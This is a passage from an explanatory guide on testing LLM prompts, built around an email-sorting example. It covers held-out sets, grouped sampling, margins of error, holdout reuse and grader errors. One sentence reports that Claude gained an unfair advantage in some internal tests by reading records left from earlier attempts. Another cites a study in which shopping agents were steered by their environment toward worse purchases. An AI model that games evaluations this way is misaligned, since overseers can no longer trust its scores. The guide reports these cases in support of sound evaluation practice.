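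| | Plain editor | Full tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the final test set | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Test cases that exposed a failure | 27% | 52% |
| Categories of comment covered, out of 24 | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| Words in the final prompt | 81 | 111 |
| Prompts that included concrete examples | 2 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Agreement with the participant's labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The rise from 0.56 to 0.69 was statistically significant. It is the most important result because the 20 comments came from real websites and participants had not used them to write their prompts.

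The plain editor lacked generated cases, similar inputs and suggested revisions, so the study can't show which of these features helped. The participants also labeled the comments after writing their prompts, so the tool may have influenced what they considered a problematic comment as well as their instructions.

The tool reports accuracy on the growing test set after every revision, but this is a development score. A case is no longer held out once someone uses it to revise the prompt, however unfamiliar it was when the team found it. The score can also be too low before a revision, because many of the cases were added when the prompt failed on them, and too high afterward, because the user changes the prompt until it passes. Lee and Kahng avoided both problems by measuring their main result on separate comments.

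The email team can do something similar by treating each discovery as a new kind of email. If the prompt misfiles a Spanish message with two requests, the team collects ten more like it, uses five to revise the prompt, and saves the other five for a later test. The five it used are still worth rerunning after each later change, to check that the prompt still handles them correctly.

### People who have not seen the prompt

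A team can also ask for cases from people who haven't seen the prompt or the development emails. For example, it can give a new employee a short description of the task and ask for 20 emails that a customer might send. The employee can't tailor the emails to the prompt's rules or copy the team's examples.

The evidence that outsiders find cases the developers missed is indirect. In the CheckList session, Microsoft's team thought of tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had not, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" that run several words together. But in the experiment, the unaided participants covered only about three of the ten abilities, even though nearly all of these participants were new to the task. Outsiders will probably do better with a list of features to vary.

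### Real users in place of scripted ones

Someone who invents a customer's email knows what information the shop needs and tends to include all of it, but a real customer may leave some out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this difference can matter.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Given the full scenarios, the models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time.

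Bean and colleagues then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Some consulted one of the three models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. With a model, people identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better at identifying conditions and about equally well at choosing an action.

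In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something the model needed, and only seven of those people added details later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

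Testing with simulated patients would not have revealed the size of the problem. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. Their answers also varied much less than real people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. Their results only weakly predicted in which scenarios real people would choose the right action, and did not predict in which scenarios people would name a relevant condition.

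The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants weren't ill but were acting out a written scenario. These limits don't explain why the same models did much better when given complete descriptions than when talking with people. The email team's agent could have the same trouble. The team's own test emails give an order number and a reason, while a customer might write "it's broken again" and ignore the agent's question about which item.

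### Whether generated cases share the same blind spots

One objection to generated tests is that a model will overlook the same inputs as the model it is testing. If it starts from the team's examples, it may also stay close to what the team already knows. The simulated patients are the best evidence for this objection, since they behaved more alike than real people do and struggled with different scenarios than real people did. But they all came from one model with one set of instructions, so a more varied group might have done better.

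Lee and Kahng's results are mixed. A participant complained that the generated examples "were not very diverse and seemed similar." Test sets made with the full tool had about six more cases than those made by hand but covered only about two more categories, although added cases normally bring fewer new categories as a set grows. The cases in the tool-made sets exposed failures about twice as often as those in the handmade sets.

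Generated cases therefore seem more useful for finding weaknesses in a prompt than for predicting what customers will send. The email team could check this by generating 200 emails, sampling 200 real ones, and counting the real emails of kinds missing from the generated set. Those emails are also good starting points for generating more.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Developers can also overlook something they want from the output. Suppose the shop wants replies in the customer's language. The model has always done this, so nobody has put it in the prompt or tested for it.

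In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle such unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that each included half of a task's requirements and measured how often the models met the missing ones.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models reached that level in 70.7% of cases for format requirements, but in only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travelers about bad weather. Developers can also easily miss conditional requirements, because a handful of examples may never trigger the condition.

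An unstated requirement can also fail when the provider updates the model. Across updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A team that had not written this requirement down would have had no test for it.

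Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when there were 19. Yang and colleagues therefore built an optimizer that chooses which requirements to state. It raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the drop is probably smaller now. The email team can still keep one list of everything it wants, test all of it, and put in the prompt only what the model doesn't do by default.

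### Changing the wording or the model

A test result applies to one wording of the prompt and one model. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured how scores changed with formatting choices that carry no meaning, such as capitalization, spacing and the marks between parts of a prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews that work and later studies of paraphrases. In one paraphrase study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best.

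In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring method caused much of this sensitivity. Many benchmarks extract an answer with a fixed pattern, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can count as wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

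As with reordered demonstrations, individual answers can change even when the average is stable. People checked 300 of the questions by hand, and only 73% got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. Only 52% of the hardest science questions did. For the email team, two wordings can therefore have the same score but misfile different customers' emails.

The scoring problem can also be a real fault in a product. If the shop's software expects the single word "refund" and the model writes "This is a refund request", a benchmark judge would accept the answer, but the email might never reach the refund desk. Sharma and colleagues saw this kind of failure in GPT-3.5, which often put "Output:" before its answer when the prompt asked for the label alone.

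Most of these measurements come from older models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, concludes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still react to changes in phrasing, output format and available tools. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reworded ethical dilemmas and found that some models were extremely sensitive to the wording in some scenarios, while other combinations of model and scenario stayed stable. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapping letters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on school math problems from 90% to 70%, even when it reasoned step by step.

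Newer models provide clearer evidence that results depend on the model version and its settings. *CAVEAT* (2026) measured how often shopping agents made the best purchase while their environment steered them toward worse ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. The older GPT-5.5 did so 11.7% of the time at low effort. Steering is a different problem from wording, but a team that switched models or lowered the effort to save money could see changes of a similar size, so it should rerun its tests after either change.

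Rewording the prompt can also help a team find new cases. The email team could write three paraphrases of its prompt and run all four versions on a few thousand unlabeled emails. If two versions put an email in different groups, at least one of them is wrong, or the team has not yet decided where that kind of email belongs. The team should read these emails first. It will still miss any email that all four versions misfile in the same way, so it should also read some of the emails on which they agree.

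## Running an independent test and stating what it supports

The email team has now found emails in Spanish, follow-ups and emails with two requests, and has revised its sorting prompt to handle them. All of those emails are now development examples, so the team still needs a final test on held-out ones. The order of the steps matters, because several of them are worthless once someone has seen the results:

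1. Write down the claim, such as "This prompt puts at least 75% of the shop's incoming emails in the right group."
2. Divide the available emails into development examples for writing the prompt, validation examples for choosing between versions, and final test examples.
3. Keep related emails together, so that no customer, topic or source appears in more than one part.
4. Fix the scoring rule.
5. Lock the final set away from everyone who works on the prompt.
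6. Run the finished prompt on the final set once.
7. Report the score, its margin of error, where the emails came from and how many prompts the team tested on them.

The team states the claim first because it determines which emails they need and how many. Stating it first also keeps them from seeing a score of 71% and then setting the goal at 70%.

The scoring rule must cover unclear cases, such as an email that could belong in two groups. Anthropic recommends test cases that two experts would independently judge the same way. Two people can therefore label the final emails separately and settle their disagreements before the prompt runs.

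Locking the set means keeping it away from software as well as people. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left from earlier attempts.

Suppose the team draws 400 new emails at random and the prompt sorts 320 of them correctly, or 80%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.039,$$

or 3.9 points. The prompt's accuracy on the inbox is probably between 76% and 84%, which supports the claim of at least 75%.

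### Keeping related emails together

Customers often write more than once about the same problem. If one message about a missing lamp goes into the development set and the next goes into the final test set, the test contains a near-copy of an email the team has already worked on. Splitting the emails at random would create many such pairs, so the team should keep all of a customer's emails in the same set. Complaints about one late shipment also belong together, even if 50 different people wrote them. If the claim is about future emails, the final test set should come from a later period than the development set.

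Related emails also make a final set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the 400 emails are ten from each of 40 customers. Someone who writes one confusing email will probably write another, so the team learns less from a second email by the same person than from an email by someone new. If each customer contributes $m$ emails, and the results for two emails from one customer have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ emails are worth only

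$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 400 emails are worth about 143, and the margin grows from 3.9 points to 6.6. The score is still 80%, but the interval now runs from 73% to 87%, so the result no longer supports the claim.

This effect is much larger on some real tests than on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while grouping them by passage gave 1.34, about three times as much. For RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, grouping raised the standard error by 10%.

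A team can estimate the effect from its own results by resampling whole groups. It draws 40 customers at random from its 40, allowing repeats, calculates the score across all their emails, and does this a few thousand times to see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for paraphrases, resampling each question together with all its rewordings. The email team would need to do the same if it wrote ten variations on each of 40 emails.

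### A test with no shared topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, from October 2026, illustrates most of these steps. The agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. An automatic optimizer revised its two prompts using 24 training tasks and chose the version that did best on 24 validation tasks. The final test had 500 tasks on 254 topics. The researchers kept all tasks on the same topic in one set.

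Every task received a score from 0 to 1. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers earned credit for working links, relevant sources, sources that supported the claims, and correctly numbered citations.

| | Original prompts | Optimized prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation tasks | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 test tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The improvement is real, with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107, but the validation tasks overstated it by a factor of about 2.6. The interval may be slightly too narrow because it treats the 500 tasks as independent, although there are about two per topic. This barely weakens the conclusion, since scores rose on 166 topics and fell on only 80.

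The researchers then repeated the whole optimization twice and got test gains of 0.130 and 0.112, so the headline figure is the smallest of the three. The difference between the validation gain and the test gain ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. A team therefore can't measure this difference once and subtract it from later validation scores.

Nearly half the text of the winning prompts is an answer key that pairs training questions with their answers. The researchers conclude that this key did not help, because the optimized prompts beat the original ones by only 0.090 on the 24 training questions, about the same as on new topics. They attribute the inflated validation score to the selection effect on 24 tasks with a noisy grader, rather than to memorization. However, the agent already answered 92% of the training questions correctly with its original prompts, so an answer key could add little.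 It could matter more in a task where the model knows fewer of the answers.

A gain of 0.079 also doesn't mean the agent answered 7.9% more questions correctly. On 200 of the test tasks, the share of correct answers rose from 89.5% to 92.5%, while the average share of citations that supported their claims rose from 52.7% to 62.2%. The study supports a claim that the new prompts improve this agent's citations on new topics in one news collection, but not that they would help with legal research or a different agent.

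### Comparing two prompts on the same emails

The team often wants to know whether a new prompt is better than the current one. It can run both on the same 400 emails and count how often their outputs differ.

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 298 | 22 |
| Old prompt wrong | 40 | 40 |

The new prompt fixes 40 emails and breaks 22, a gain of 18 emails or 4.5 points. As with Mitra and Mahmud's revisions, only the changed answers matter, and McNemar's test is the standard way to weigh them:

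$$z = \frac{40-22}{\sqrt{40+22}} \approx 2.3.$$

If the prompts were equally good, chance would split the disagreements this unevenly only about 3% of the time. If the team had instead tested each prompt on a different set of 400 emails and got the same scores, 80% and 84.5%, $z$ would be about 1.7. That is too low to rule out luck at the usual 5% level, because one set might have been easier. Testing both prompts on the same emails removes that possibility without requiring extra runs.

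McNemar's test assumes the emails are independent. If they came from 40 customers and the differences between the prompts were as strongly correlated as in the earlier example, $z$ would fall to about 1.4.

Miller gives a formula for deciding in advance how many cases a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the 5% level, the team needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

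emails, where $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two prompts' results on one email. This is roughly the share of emails on which they disagree, here 15.5%. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 120 emails, a 4.5-point difference about 600, and a 3-point difference about 1,350. The email team was therefore a little lucky to get a clear result with 400.

### Running the same test several times

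Models can give different answers to the same input. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, notes that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation "prediction noise" and separates it from "data noise", which comes from the questions that happen to be in the test. The two variances add up to the total variance, and repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise.

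Suppose the prompt always sorts 70% of emails correctly, always gets 10% wrong, and gets each of the remaining 20% right half the time. Its accuracy is 80%, and one run on 400 emails has a margin of error of 3.9 points. Averaging five runs reduces the margin to 3.4 points, and more runs cannot bring it below 3.25. The five runs produce 2,000 answers but cover only 400 emails. A team that treated the answers as 2,000 separate emails would report a margin of 1.8 points, about half the true one.

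Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two prompts or models. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the data noise cancels out when they answer the same test. Most of the remaining noise is prediction noise. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that solve about half of them, the smallest difference an ordinary comparison can detect is about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

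The team should test the model with the settings it will use in the shop, including the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior under test and can make the results vary more from question to question.

An average can also hide inconsistency that matters to users. Anthropic points out that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. If customers will rely on an agent for the same job repeatedly, the team should report how often it succeeds on all of several attempts.

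### When 20 to 50 tasks are enough

Few teams have hundreds of labeled cases when they start. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because changes made early in development tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder sets.

To reach significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, a revision has to fix at least six cases, even if it breaks none. That is a gain of 30 percentage points on a set of 20 cases, or 12 points on a set of 50. A team might well see a gain that large after giving its agent the ability to read photos, but almost certainly won't when choosing between two polished wordings.

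But a set of past failures can't show how often the agent succeeds on the whole inbox, and Anthropic warns that automated tests can create "false confidence" if they don't match real use. A small set is good for starting development, and the team can run the final test later, when it has a result to claim.

### Looking at the final test again

Suppose the prompt scores 80% on the final test but the team had hoped for 85%. The team rewords the prompt and retests it until a version scores 85%. Selection now affects the score on the final emails too, even if nobody on the team has read the emails.

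*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading a reused held-out set can be. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label, used the held-out examples to confirm each one, and combined the best 500. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out score was inflated, despite the set's size, because the analyst had used the set in thousands of small decisions.

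Dwork and colleagues also prove a limit on how much earlier feedback can raise the risk of a misleading result. Suppose this risk is 5% for any prompt chosen without seeing earlier results. If the earlier feedback could have taken $N$ different forms, the risk for the next prompt is at most $N$ times as high. Three pass-or-fail answers can take eight forms, so the risk is at most 40%, and the team can bring that limit back to 5% by using a test that is eight times as strict. Three exact scores out of 400 can take more than 64 million forms, so the limit is too high to guarantee anything. Real teams seldom come near this worst case, but it is a good reason for whoever keeps the final set to answer only "pass" or "fail".

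Their reusable holdout applies the same idea automatically. The team submits a prompt, and a program compares its development score with its held-out score. If the two are close, the program returns only the development score. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts that answer against a fixed limit. This prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels. However, most prompt teams have too few examples for the formal guarantee. By the paper's general formula, ten checks accurate to within 10 points would require about a million examples.

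*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for competitions where entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the margin. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 80%, a prompt that scores 81.5% still appears as 80%, while one that scores 84.5% appears as 84%. Entrants therefore can't build on tiny gains that may be luck. The leaderboard's worst-case error grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than an ordinary leaderboard's.

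In practice, reuse has often done less harm than this theory allows. Blum and Hardt also examined a real Kaggle competition, where the ordinary leaderboard's errors were generally no larger than chance would produce. Recht and colleagues found that a slight change in the images affected accuracy more than years of reuse did. When they built the new ImageNet test from only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracies. Researchers had probably tuned more heavily against CIFAR-10 than against ImageNet, because experiments on it take less compute, but its models showed no more overfitting from reuse.

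A prompt team with only 400 emails has less protection against the effects of reusing its test set, and it learns much more than a score if it reads the emails that the prompt got wrong. But the image results suggest that an old test set can mislead a team even if nobody has reused it. If the shop starts selling furniture, 400 emails from before the change are a poor test for the current inbox. Reusing recent emails could mislead the team less than using the old ones for the first time.

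Once the team has read the errors, it should treat the final emails as development examples and collect new emails to test its next claim.

### Checking the grader

The sorting prompt's output can be checked against right answers, but the replies that the other agent drafts have to be judged. Many teams give this job to another language model with its own prompt, and that prompt can overfit too. If the team rewords it until the grader agrees with people on all 15 replies in a set, that perfect agreement is only a development score. To test the grader, the team needs more replies that people have judged and that nobody used to adjust it.

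The human standard can also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Suppose the email team starts by asking for polite, accurate replies. After reading 30, it notices that some promise a refund by Friday, which the shop can't guarantee, so it adds a rule against promising dates.

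Criteria drift makes it hard to fix a scoring rule in advance, but the team can revise the criteria while reading development and validation replies, then freeze them before the final test. If the final replies reveal another problem, the team should report the score under the frozen rule and describe the problem separately. It can add a criterion for the next test, as long as it grades the old and new prompts by the same rule.

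A team should count a grader's lenient and strict errors separately, because its rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether its errors lean the same way. In the study of the deep-research agent, one of the authors checked the model's verdicts by hand. The grader that checked whether sources supported the claims agreed with the author 80% of the time, and seven of its nine errors were lenient. The one that checked relevance agreed 78% of the time, and all ten of its errors were strict. Both samples were small, and only one person checked them.

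If a grader accepts a share $a$ of good replies and a share $b$ of bad ones, and a share $p$ of all replies are good, then it will accept

$$a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

of them. Suppose it accepts 98% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. An agent that writes 70% good replies would then score about 81%, even though the grader's verdicts are right 87% of the time. Improvements would also look smaller than they are, since a true gain of 10 points would raise the score by only 5.8.

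A team can solve this formula for $p$, but $a$ and $b$ are estimated from a limited number of human verdicts, so the corrected score has a wider margin of error than the original. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites recent work by Feng and colleagues on how to account for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

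Graders can also be faulty. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of agents. One fault was that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the grading and unclear tasks and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Reading some graded outputs during validation can catch such faults before the final test.

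### Matching the claim to the held-out cases

Even a perfect test supports only claims about cases like the held-out ones. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of generality for agent benchmarks and argues that a broader claim needs held-out cases that differ more from the development examples. The table applies these levels to the email team.

| Level | What the team wants to claim | What it has to hold out |
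|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | The prompt sorts emails like those in the original folder | Other emails from that folder |
| Task-specific | The prompt sorts the shop's emails, even as they change | Emails from later months, about new products or of new kinds |
| Domain-general | The agent can do customer-service work | Whole tasks, such as arranging a return |
| Fully general | The agent can do office work of any kind | Whole fields, such as bookkeeping |

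Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that only five had suitable held-out cases or plans to add them. Those five included only one of the eight benchmarks that seemed intended to cover a whole domain.

WebArena, one of the benchmarks Kapoor and colleagues examined, contains 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, partly by following procedures written for those tasks. To open someone's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, it added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This would fail if the site changed its addresses, and it wouldn't work on most other sites. The researchers don't fault STeP's developers, who had set out to handle a known list of tasks. But a company choosing an agent could easily misread the 35.8% as STeP's success rate on general web work.

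*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends holding out both tasks and whole environments, such as websites. For the email team's agent, that would mean testing it at another shop, which is necessary only if the team plans to sell the agent.

The team can report something like this: "We drew 400 emails at random from the November inbox, none from customers whose emails we had used in development. The prompt chose the right group for 80% of them, with a 95% interval of 76 to 84%. We tested one prompt, once, with the shop's model and settings." This result supports the claim that the prompt is at least 75% accurate on an inbox like November's. To claim that the prompt also works on Spanish emails, the team has to report how many of the 400 were in Spanish, with a separate score and margin for them. If there were 40 and the prompt sorted 80% of them correctly, the margin would be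 about 12 points.
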